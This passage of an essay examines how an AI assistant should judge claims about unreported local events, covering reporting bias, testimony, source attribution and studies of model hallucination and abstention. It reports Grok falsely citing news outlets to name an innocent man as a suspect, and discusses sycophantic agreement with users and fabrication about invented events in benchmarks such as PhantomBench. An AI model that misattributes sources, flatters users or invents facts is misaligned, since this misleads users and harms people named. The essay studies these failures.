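The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and r is the hardest one to supply. To measure it, a researcher needs a list of events that doesn't depend on the news.

In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) used such a list for the war in Afghanistan, a military database of almost all insurgent attacks. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the international news. Because of this difference, phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news-based data, although it had no effect in the military data. An assistant that used one value of r for every village would make the same mistake and conclude that the least connected places were the most peaceful.

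The contrast between the explosion and the supper assumes that serious events get reported everywhere. Weidmann likewise assumes that an attack with 20 dead will reach the news with or without phone coverage, and uses this to test for reporting bias in other data. The test relies on the assumption and doesn't prove it. Attacks in a war are also very different from council votes and street parties, and a village event may appear on a local site that no international agency reads. But the finding from Afghanistan that r can differ a great deal between two places for the same kind of event still applies.

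When no independent list exists, two incomplete sources can partly replace it. The political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan borrowed a method for this from wildlife biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one newspaper reports 40 events in a district in a year, a second reports 30, and 12 appear in both. The second newspaper reported 12 of the first one's 40 events, or 30%. If the second newspaper also reported 30% of all events, its 30 reports imply a total of about 100. Together the newspapers reported 58 events, so r is about 0.58, and about 42 events appeared in neither.

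This calculation assumes that the newspapers choose their stories independently. If they copy each other or both favor dramatic stories, their coverage will overlap more than the method assumes. With 20 events in common instead of 12, the same method gives a total of 60, of which the newspapers reported 50, and r appears to be 0.83. Local newspapers often work from the same press releases, so the method will tend to make coverage look more complete than it is. An assistant that relied on such an estimate would give a missing report too much weight as evidence against a claim.

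Many places no longer have two newspapers to compare. In 2025 the Medill journalism school at Northwestern University counted 213 counties in the United States with no local news outlet and another 1,524 with only one. Residents still share local news, often in Facebook groups and messaging apps. This may keep events from being forgotten locally, but it does little for an assistant whose search tool can't read those posts.

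Reports also disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of sampled web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. If half of all school fairs in 2013 left a report, and the reports vanished at that rate, a search ten years later could find a report for only 31% of the fairs. If a fair was 70% likely to have happened before the search, finding no report would have lowered the estimate to 54% at the time, but only to 62% ten years later. A missing report is therefore weak evidence against an event in the first hours, stronger evidence after a few days or weeks, and then gradually weaker evidence as pages go offline.

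### When nobody knows the reporting probability

These studies give averages for large groups of events, but an assistant has to judge a single parish supper. The philosopher John Lange raised this difficulty for historians in 1966. He argued that an event may be the only one of its kind, and that it may then be impossible to say how likely a report was, or even whether a report was more likely than not.

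Milstead replies that a historian can still work with the highest and lowest values that seem reasonable. Suppose an assistant thinks that the prior for a school fair is between 0.6 and 0.8, and that r is between 0.1 and 0.5. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance that the fair took place is between 43% and 78%. That range is too wide for a verdict, and the assistant should say so. For the explosion, with the same range of priors and an r between 0.9 and 0.99, the chance is between about 1% and 29%. The assistant still doesn't know the exact figure, but it can answer "probably not" because that is correct for every value in the range.

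The assistant can also look for evidence about r itself. The geologist Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses, faced a similar problem. The rocks show few signs that the Earth's plates were moving during a period that began about 1.6 billion years ago, either because the plates moved little or because the evidence has since been destroyed. Stern argues that they moved little, because signs of movement survive from both before and after that period. The assistant can make the same comparison for a parish. If the parish website has photographs of the harvest supper in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and of the carol service in December 2026, the lack of anything about the 2026 supper suggests that it didn't take place. The missing report would be almost no evidence of that if the website had never shown a supper.

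Stern's argument can fail if something unusual destroyed the evidence from that one period, and an inference from a report missing from a parish website can fail in the same way. The volunteer who posted the photographs may have been ill that autumn. But the assistant can check for this, for instance by seeing whether the website shows anything else from those weeks. Brewer thinks silence should be taken seriously even where it is weak evidence, because asking why there is no record leads to new questions that researchers can investigate. An assistant that stops at "I cannot confirm that" would have no reason to look at the carol service.

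A harder problem arises when the unreported events are the ones powerful people would prefer to ignore. Bayruns García describes a white factory worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s who hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. The worker rejects this because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. The colleague is right, but prejudice makes reporters less likely to believe and publish such accounts, and the structure of an unjust society makes the published ones less likely to reach people like the worker. In the formula, injustice lowers both r and s, but the worker still assumes that both are high.

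More careful arithmetic would not catch the worker's mistake. As Levy observes, wrongly relying on news coverage may feel no different from rightly relying on it. An assistant would be especially prone to this error if it learned from news archives what kinds of events get reported, since the archives contain no trace of the events that newspapers ignored. Defenders of the graded view can answer that the formula at least shows where the error lies. If an assistant knows that newspapers rarely cover complaints against the police, it should set r low for such complaints and treat a missing report as almost no evidence that nothing happened. This reply is sound, but it requires someone to have already documented the lack of coverage.

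### Prejudice in the prior

The prior creates a similar risk. Suppose one person asks about a stabbing last night near a housing estate with a bad reputation, and another asks about one in a quiet suburb. Before searching, an assistant might put the probability at 60% for the estate and 20% for the suburb. If rs is 0.5, an empty search lowers these to 43% and 11%. The remaining difference comes entirely from what the assistant believed before it searched. Some of that belief may reflect real crime rates, but some will come from slanted training text. Bayruns García cites research showing that American news reports over-represent Black and Latino people as criminals.

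When a report is very likely and the search is good, a missing report largely outweighs the prior. If rs is 0.95, the estimates fall to 7% for the estate and 1% for the suburb, so the answer is "probably not" for both. The prior matters most when rs is low, so the graded view depends most on the model's preconceptions for the places with the thinnest records.

One remedy is to base priors on counts of events instead of impressions of places. The number of stabbings recorded on the estate in the past year gives a much lower starting point for any one night than the estate's reputation suggests. Recorded crime is also biased, because the police find more crime where they look harder, but other people can at least check a count. The assistant can also state its starting point so that a resident who knows better can correct it. An assistant that takes the graded view need not publish every estimate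 it makes, so the high threshold for accusations against named people still applies.

### Numbers that look too exact

If an assistant tells a parent that there is a 63% chance the fair took place, the parent may assume the figure is based on measurements. But it may come from multiplying three guesses together, and a slightly different guess about r would have changed it by ten points. An assistant can be well calibrated over thousands of claims and still have very little basis for its figure for this one fair.

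Defenders of the view can keep the reasoning without stating a number. "A blast that killed three people would be all over the regional news by now, and I found nothing, so I doubt that it happened" contains a prior, a reporting probability and an account of the search. The person who asked can also challenge each part, which a bare "10%" would not let them do. For example, a resident might reply that the regional newspaper closed in the spring, which would give the assistant a good reason to put r much lower.

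## The view that the assistant should report who says what and leave the verdict to the user

A search may find no report of a local explosion because the regional newspaper closed in the spring. A resident who knows about the closure may also know whether the explosion happened. On this view, the assistant should treat both its search results and the resident's account as statements that particular people made at particular times. It should say what it searched, what each source reports and how close each source was to the event. It should then name someone who could confirm whether the explosion happened, and leave the conclusion to the user.

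A source's closeness to the event matters more than the number of pages that repeat the claim. The council engineer who put up the barriers at a bridge knows first-hand that it is closed. A newspaper that telephoned the engineer has the information second-hand, and nine websites that copied the newspaper add no further evidence. "Ten sites report the closure" would be accurate but misleading. "The newspaper reported it on Tuesday after speaking to the council, and nine sites repeat the story" shows the reader that there is only one original report.

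Models can't be relied on to discount repetition when they choose between sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 freely downloadable models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and events, and attributed each statement to an invented source. The models generally chose a government agency's statement over a newspaper's, and a newspaper's over one from a private person or a social media account. That order is reasonable for a road closure, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse it. Given the option "Can't be answered", most of the models still usually picked a side, although nothing they had read settled the question. An assistant that shows the user both statements would have to avoid doing the same.

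### How reference librarians answer

Reference librarians have long answered questions in roughly this way. Their American professional body, the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), revised its guidelines in 2023, and *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024) reproduces them in Chinese and English. Under these guidelines, a librarian should ask what the person has already tried, invite their ideas, and explain the choice of sources and search terms. If the question is beyond the library's scope, the librarian should say so and help find the right institution. Under RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, approved in September 2025, librarians should also include the user in the search where possible. If an assistant discloses its search terms, a resident can point out that the village uses a different name for the festival.

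Librarians don't always follow their own rule to cite sources. In *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, Agosto and Anderton (2007) telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five simple questions each. About 94% of the answers were correct, but in 86 of the 125 calls the librarian mentioned no source. Librarians mostly left out the source when they were likely to know the answer already. For example, 23 of the 25 gave none for the date of Valentine's Day, compared with 8 for the population of Montana.

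A model may likewise give no source for a festival that takes place every year. But someone who calls a library can't tell whether an answer without a source is correct. Agosto and Anderton argue that callers want the librarian to find an authoritative source that contains the answer, and aren't asking whether the librarian knows it.

### Google's notices about poor results

Google has also warned searchers about a thin record without judging the claim they were checking. One notice says that the results are changing quickly and that reliable sources may need time to add information. Google's example was a search for a UFO filmed at 106 miles an hour, and it suggested checking back later. Another notice reads "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search", and Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* recommends trying more general words. Google explained that such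 a notice describes the whole page of results, hides none of them, and doesn't mean that nothing helpful exists.

When a crash happened an hour ago, "check back later" is good advice. An assistant can improve on it by saying that the police have not yet issued a statement and telling the user where the police usually publish statements.

Google's notices were rare and erratic. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million searches that people had recommended on social media, and repeated them twice over the following year. About 1% produced a notice, nearly always saying that the results were a poor match for the search. The notice about low-quality results appeared for 301 searches in October 2023. When the researchers repeated those 301 every few hours in June 2024, the notice came and went for 90 of them (Williams, 2025,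 *The Quiet Disappearance of Google’s Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*). In September 2024 it appeared for none of the 1.4 million, although the results had hardly improved, and Google did not announce that it had dropped the notice. The researchers' own classifier flagged 29 to 58 times as many low-quality pages of results as Google had.

These searches leaned towards politics, health and conspiracy theories, so the figures don't show how often a search about a village fair would produce a notice. But they do show a risk that people who sometimes see a warning may take its absence as reassurance. An assistant should therefore describe its search whenever the record is thin, not only when an undisclosed score falls below some limit.

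### The resident as a witness

A librarian usually assumes that the person at the desk lacks the information, but someone who tells an assistant "the bridge on our road closed yesterday" may have better information than any web page. Philosophers call such a statement testimony. As Gelfert explains in *Testimony* (2018), most of them accept that people learn a great deal from one another's word, but they disagree about how this happens and when a hearer may believe what someone says.

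One side follows the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Its central principle, as Graham (2016) states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, is that a person is entitled to accept what somebody intelligibly presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. In a supporting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a traveller in a new country asks a stranger for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Believing this seems reasonable, even though the traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger. If people needed independent reasons to trust every speaker, they would seldom be justified in believing what they hear.

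The other side follows David Hume and holds that a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking a speaker is reliable before believing them. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a general right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". People lie and make honest mistakes, and on some subjects they often say false things. Fricker argues that a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent, where competent means in a position to be right about this particular matter.

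An assistant that followed Reid would accept the claim that the bridge is closed unless it found a stronger reason to reject it, such as a council notice from this morning that the bridge had reopened. An empty search would seldom be such a reason, because a closure on a minor road may never be reported online.

An assistant that followed Fricker would first consider how the resident knows. Someone who lives on the road has probably seen the barriers, and someone asking for a detour has little to gain by inventing them. Fricker also sometimes allows the hearer to assume sincerity and competence unless there are signs otherwise. The bridge claim easily passes this assessment, so the two sides would treat it in almost the same way.

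Reid and Fricker differ more over the claim "the police arrested the man at number 12 yesterday". Reid's principle would let the assistant accept this too, if it had no reason to doubt it. On Fricker's approach, a neighbour who saw a police car is competent to say that the police came, but not that they arrested anyone. The neighbour might also have a grudge.

Neither theory applies neatly to an assistant. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy, but a model may lack that last ability. Some users also invent events to test the assistant, which gives it a reason for doubt that the traveller lacks. Fricker's hearer can judge sincerity partly from a speaker's tone of voice, which typed text doesn't convey. Even face to face, people are poor at spotting false statements, according to research that the Stanford Encyclopedia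 of Philosophy cites as an objection to views like Fricker's. Competence is easier to check, because the assistant can ask whether the user saw the event themselves.

### Helping without vouching for the claim

Both theories are about what a hearer may believe, but an assistant also has to decide what to say. It can plan a detour on the assumption that the bridge is closed without asserting that it is, and if the resident is wrong, the detour wastes a few minutes. But if the assistant tells another driver "the bridge is closed", it presents one person's unchecked claim as fact. Even repeating the claim to the resident without attribution can mislead, because the resident may take the reply as independent confirmation and forward it to neighbors.

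Here is a reply that keeps the two apart, with invented details:

> I'll assume the bridge is closed and plan your route through Ashby, which adds about four miles. I searched for "Mill Bridge closed" and the name of your road, and found no report of a closure besides yours. The county's roadworks page doesn't list one, but it was last updated on Monday, before the closure you describe. The local paper last mentioned the bridge in March, when the council was planning an inspection. The county highways office can confirm the closure and tell you how long it should last. If you've seen the barriers yourself, is there a sign with a reopening date?

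In the reply, the assistant explains why the county's page doesn't contradict the resident. It ends by asking how the resident learned of the closure, since they may have personally read a sign that isn't online. If the resident says a neighbour mentioned it, the assistant should treat the report as second-hand.

The referral to the highways office matters because an assistant may be unable to check the claim. The right office depends on the claim, and its answer may not fully settle the matter.

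| Claim | Who could settle it | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The festival is on this weekend | The organiser or the town hall | Bad weather may still cancel it. |
| The council voted to close the pool | The council clerk or the minutes | A later meeting may reverse the vote. |
| The bridge is closed | The highways office | Pedestrians may still be able to cross. |
| The police arrested someone | The police press office or a published police log | An arrest is not a charge or a conviction. |
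| The school fair took place | The school office | Nobody may answer until Monday. |

A local reporter may know about any of these, and can often say who else to ask.

### Rumours about named people

Reporting who said what can spread an accusation, even if the report is accurate. "Several residents say that the police arrested the pharmacist" may accurately describe what residents say, but it also passes the rumour on to someone who might not have heard it.

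NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) describes a worse case. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot at a Utah university in September 2025, a rumour spread that an innocent man was the suspect. When users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether this was true, Grok replied that he was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports" from CNN, the New York Times and Fox News. None of them had reported this. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was there at the time of the shooting.

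Defenders can fairly say that the attribution was false, and that an honest one would have helped him because none of these outlets has named him. An assistant should cite a source only if the user can open it and find the statement there. But Grok could also have harmed him by replying truthfully that many posts on X named him. For accusations, then, this view needs the same high threshold as the abstaining view. The assistant should pass on an accusation only from an accountable source, such as a police statement or a court record. Otherwise it can say that it found no such source, without repeating what the posts allege.

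### Agreeing with whatever the user says

An assistant that treats users as witnesses may start agreeing with them, because people tend to like agreement and developers train assistants partly on people's ratings. A man who says the council rigged the vote on the pool may have attended the meeting, but he probably didn't see any rigging.

By attributing each claim to its source, the assistant can disagree with the user without calling him a liar. It can say, "You say that the vote was rigged. The minutes record seven votes to four, and I found no complaint about the count." It should treat the user as a witness only to what he could have seen or heard. If he makes the accusation three times, it still has one source. A model may nonetheless be swayed by the repetition, as the models that Schuster and colleagues tested were. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while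 preserving at least 72% of the models' original preferences between sources, so the weakness is at least partly correctable.

The same experiment also suggests the opposite risk. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, so a model might favor an out-of-date council page over the account of a resident standing at the barrier. But the individuals in the experiment were names attached to documents, not users in a conversation, so it can't show whether an assistant would defer too much or too little to the resident.

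### Leaving the work to the user

A list of sources with their dates is a poor answer for someone driving to a hospital who wants to know which road to take. The driver may not be able to check with the highways office, because it is shut or because they are visiting and don't speak the language well enough to phone. Some users also can't weigh the sources. A worried relative, for example, may not know what to conclude from the absence of reports of an explosion.

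One reply draws on the librarians' guidelines, under which librarians should help people judge whether information is accurate, authoritative, current and free of bias, not just hand over documents. An assistant can likewise say which source is closest to the event and whether a lack of reports means much. A rule against ever giving a verdict would make answers worse when a good source settles the matter. In that case, the assistant should begin with the answer: "Yes, the county closed the bridge at noon yesterday, according to its roadworks page."

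When the sources don't settle the matter, the assistant can still recommend what to do. It can tell the driver to take the road through Ashby, because the bridge may be closed and the detour adds only four miles. It can advise someone planning a three-hour drive to a festival, with only a travel agency's poster as evidence, to call the town hall first.

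## Whether models notice the gaps in their local knowledge

All three views depend on an assistant noticing when it has no information about an event. A model that mistakes its guess about the Jurilovca festival for knowledge has no reason to abstain, give a cautious estimate or look for a source. Training leaves models with large gaps in their knowledge of small places, and experiments with invented events suggest that they notice such gaps only some of the time.

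### Why models learn rare facts badly

When thousands of documents repeat a fact, training adjusts a model's weights in much the same direction thousands of times. A local event, such as a council's vote to close a swimming pool, may lead to only one such adjustment, which training on later text can partly undo.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in a large trivia set. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. These counts may overstate how much the model had to learn from, because when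 the researchers read a sample of 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder by training a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so having many relevant documents probably helped the model answer them. The model did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, whether or not those documents were removed.

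Larger models at the time were only slightly better at answering questions about obscure subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked ten models 14,000 questions about subjects that ranged from famous to obscure, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Models could also get some obscure facts right without having learned them, such as by guessing a nationality from a name. A model could likewise guess from the name "Festivalul Borșului Lipovenesc" that the festival takes place in Romania, and a user might then assume that the model knew about the festival.

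Those models are now very old, and newer ones have learned far more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact was counted as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The strongest models had stored nearly as many facts from little-read pages as from popular ones, but were worse at recalling the obscure ones, often by more than 25 percentage points. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

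A recent model that fails to answer a question about a local event may therefore have been trained on text about it. It might be able to complete a newspaper's sentence about the reopening of a town's lido, yet fail to identify which town reopened its lido that year. But Calderon and colleagues took every fact from Wikipedia, partly because developers are likely to favour it as training text. The subject of even a little-read Wikipedia article is much better documented than a parish supper, so models have probably stored far less than 95% of local events.

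Recalling only part of the record may be riskier than recalling none. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested newer models on little-known facts with more than one documented answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 recalled at least one answer for 97–98% of the facts, but gave every answer only about half the time. Reasoning before answering raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for another recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recalls a festival in Jurilovca every September, but not its suspension in 2025, can give an answer and has little to indicate that the answer is incomplete.

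### Which places models know least about

Models do worst on different places depending on the kind of local knowledge tested. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. Models did better for cities than for rural areas on the local news questions, and their answers about rural areas had less depth. On the social media questions, they did worst for densely populated areas because they struggled with slang and complicated conversations.

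Models also answered concrete, physical questions better than questions about relationships and attitudes within a community. For example, a model may be able to give the location of the village hall but not the reason two families stopped attending the supper there.

For claims about events, the news result matters most, since council votes and crashes usually appear in local news. However, Gao and Thebault-Spieker measured how well models answered, and *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker) did the same for county-level knowledge. A model that knows less about villages does little harm if it abstains more often when asked about them. Whether models do this is a separate question from how well they answer, and the theory of how they learn gives some reason to doubt it.

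### A lower limit on invention

A model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, is called a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a base model makes up facts that follow no pattern. This is the original form of the result about once-only facts described earlier. In their simplest setting, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

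hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × (F/H) − 7/√n

- n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact.
- S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.
- M is the model's miscalibration, which is 0 if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text.
- F/H is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones.

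Suppose the training text includes a million short notices about local events, and 400,000 of them record something that no other notice mentions. S is then 0.40. If M is 0.05 and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the limit is

0.40 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.34

At least 34% of the statements that this model generates about such events will be false.

The limit exists because a good predictor of text has to give some probability to events missing from its training text. By Turing's estimate, about 40% of the next batch of notices would record something new, so a calibrated model gives about 40% of its probability to such events. It can't distinguish the real ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

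The proof assumes that the training text contains only true statements, that the world doesn't change, and that the model writes freely instead of answering a question. Kalai and Vempala chose these ideal conditions to show that models hallucinate even under them, and they expect more hallucination in practice. Their most important assumption is that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. That assumption fails when events follow a pattern, as the Jurilovca festival does.

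Kalai and Vempala had a version of the limit that needed fewer assumptions, but it weakened as the training text grew, so enough text might still have eliminated hallucination. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that, under the same assumptions, a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability, however much text it was trained on. The paper defines innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training text. Making the model less calibrated doesn't help either, unless it also stops producing such statements.

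These proofs don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text poorly. Further training can move a model partway toward this behavior. For GPT-4, that training reduced hallucinations and also made the model's probabilities less well calibrated.

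The limit also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain, and their version subtracts 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. If someone asks on which day of the year a school held its fair, there are 364 wrong answers, so the deduction is about 0.005 and barely changes the limit. If someone asks whether the school held a fair at all, there is one wrong answer, so the deduction is 2. This takes the limit below zero, which means the theorem doesn't imply that a model will make any errors on that kind of question.

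### Questions about events that never happened

Asking when the fair was held presupposes that it took place. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested what difference such a presupposition makes, using things that don't exist, so models could not have learned about them.

The researchers made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. To check that none were real, they searched for each one in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion word pieces from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources, and discarded any that appeared there. About 25,500 of the inventions are names, mostly of events, including 3,567 elections, 1,854 strikes and other social issues, 920 festivals and 680 accidents. Two examples are the "Dock Hill miners' strike" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

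Jung and Gonen asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it happened or first appeared. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each reply abstained or gave information as if the thing were real. On a sample of 120 replies, its judgements agreed with those of four people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

Six small, freely downloadable models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they fabricated information in 16.2% of replies when asked whether something existed and in 33.4% when asked what it was. Without one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, these averages fall to about 10% and 23%.

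The table covers the four kinds of invented event that most resemble local event claims. Each cell gives the percentage of replies that treated the event as real, first when the question was whether it existed and then when the question was where it took place.

| Model | Festivals | Elections | Strikes and other social issues | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 15 → 10 | 13 → 5 |
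| Mistral 7B | 33 → 57 | 8 → 25 | 26 → 33 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 → 23 | 3 → 5 | 10 → 12 | 7 → 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2 → 34 | 4 → 10 | 9 → 15 | 5 → 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 → 23 | 6 → 20 | 11 → 24 | 16 → 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68 → 97 | 29 → 67 | 49 → 72 | 54 → 80 |

Five of the six models fabricated more often about every kind of event when the question presupposed that the event had happened. Qwen 3 8B almost never confirmed an invented festival when asked directly, but when asked where one took place, it named a location in a third of its replies. With such a model, a visitor would do better to ask whether the Jurilovca festival is on before asking what time it starts. A developer could also have the assistant check whether the festival is on before it answers.

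That remedy would have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, less. Given a sample of 1,200 invented names, it fabricated in 29% of replies about whether they existed, 29% about what they were, 33% about dates and 36% about places. It was wrong so often about existence that asking questions which presupposed the names were real raised the rate only a little. But with invented scientific, medical and legal terms, its rate rose from 3% when the question was whether the term existed to 35% when the question was what it meant. Perhaps a strange technical word is easier to recognize as invented than a festival with an ordinary-sounding name.

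Size and reasoning didn't reliably help. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 fabricated in 16% of replies and the 32-billion-parameter version in 43%. GPT-OSS 20B, when set to reason briefly before answering, fabricated in only 5% of replies about whether such things existed but in 80% of replies about where they were. With longer reasoning, the rate for place fell to 68%, but this excludes almost half of the replies, which the model ran out of room to finish, so the fall may not be a real improvement.

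The six models in the table date from 2024 and 2025 and have only 7 to 12 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is from 2025. The assistants that most people use at the end of 2026 run on much stronger models, which may fabricate far less often, so the difference between the two ways of asking is more useful than the rates themselves. But greater ability alone may not solve the problem, given how the larger Qwen model did. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 were also overconfident, though they were tested on real facts.

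### What the invented names leave out

Many names in PhantomBench, such as the "Polish Amarante municipal election", are odder than anything a person would make up. Someone inventing a local event would use a real town and a sensible description. When Jung and Gonen asked two people to rate a sample of names for specificity, the invented names averaged 2.6 out of 5 and rare real ones averaged 3.6. The benchmark also has no case like Jurilovca, where the festival was real but the 2026 edition was not.

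Treating every name absent from a large body of text as nonexistent is itself an argument from silence. The argument is strong for a random combination of words, but it would be weak for "the harvest supper at St Mary's", which could be absent from the text even if sixty people had attended.

Jung and Gonen also count telling the user that the event doesn't exist as abstention. This is reasonable when every event is invented, but a model could get a perfect score by denying the existence of every event it hadn't heard of.

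Jung and Gonen partly addressed this by also asking eight models about real things. They counted a thing as rare if its name appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, abstention rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare real things, but only 0.322 with those for common ones (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success came from being cautious about everything.

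Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented names to predict how models will behave on rare real ones, which are much harder to collect. This is worrying for local events because it suggests that whether a model abstains depends mainly on how unfamiliar a name is, so it would treat a real supper and an invented one in much the same way.

Even a reply that abstains can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about something related. Eleven of those 23, or 17.2% of all 64, contained false information. In one example, Qwen 3 8B replied to a question about the invented "Delta Air train crash" that no such event appeared to be well documented. It then said that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had held up a Delta plane in 2017. Sixty-four replies from a mixture of models are too few for a reliable rate, but the problem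 matters for local claims because an assistant that can't confirm an arrest might naturally mention a different one and get the details wrong.

### Why a model answers when it doesn't know

Researchers have found part of the explanation in how models process names. Javier Ferrando and colleagues, and an Anthropic team studying a Claude model in 2025, identified features inside models that indicate whether a name is familiar. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. When asked about a person or thing, the Claude model answered by default that it didn't know, but the features for a familiar name suppressed this default. Hallucinations can result when those features become active for a name the model recognises but knows little about.

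If assistants generally work this way, they could be more likely to make up answers about a well-known festival than about an obscure one. Years of photographs and menus would make the name of the Jurilovca festival familiar to a model. That familiarity could suppress the "I don't know" that a question about the 2026 edition deserved, even if the model had read nothing about that year. If the model had never come across the name, it would still say "I don't know" by default.

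*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks more generally at how a model comes to answer or abstain. Before writing each word, a model gives every possible next word a score. At the start of a reply, the researchers compared the highest score for a word that would begin an answer, such as "Yes", with the highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the higher of the two correctly predicted whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

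One study tested ten models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. The gap between the models' scores for answering and for not answering distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore contained information about which questions they couldn't answer, but they often answered anyway, with the score for answering higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

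A model computes these scores in a series of layers, each made up of many components that add to a running total. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the strength of all the components together and found that typically about 5% of them affected the choice between answering and abstaining. The components that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the total already built up.

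Moderately strengthening the later components led the models to answer about a third fewer of the unanswerable questions, but also to wrongly abstain on about 30% more of the answerable ones. An assistant adjusted this way would confirm fewer invented suppers, but it would also decline to confirm more real ones.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small program to read the components' contributions separately and decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose by 12 percentage points to 81%, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The program also improved decisions by an average of 7 points on two sets of questions that it hadn't trained on. So a model already contains some of the information it needs to abstain at the right time, and developers can extract it without making the model more cautious about everything.

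Nobody has yet shown that this works for local events. A passage with the answer removed resembles a search that missed the relevant page, but none of the questions concerned an invented festival or a real one that nobody reported on. The program also detects only whether the model has enough information to answer. If someone asks about last week's explosion and the model has no information about it, the program can signal that the model should abstain, but it can't show whether the lack of information makes the explosion less likely.

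## Whether models can tell when silence is informative

A model that finds nothing about an explosion said to have happened last week has to judge whether its sources would have mentioned it. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested a strict form of this judgement with a benchmark called CROWN-QA. Its evidence never mentions what the question asks about, and the model has to decide whether the answer is "no" or "unknown".

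### When a missing entry justifies "no"

Under the benchmark's rule, "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete for everything the question covers. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". A complete list of last year's road closures doesn't justify "no" to a question about this year's closures, and neither does half of this year's list.

Min and colleagues built matched pairs that differ only in how they describe the source of the listed facts. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is "no" if the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, but "unknown" if they come from a "highlights digest".

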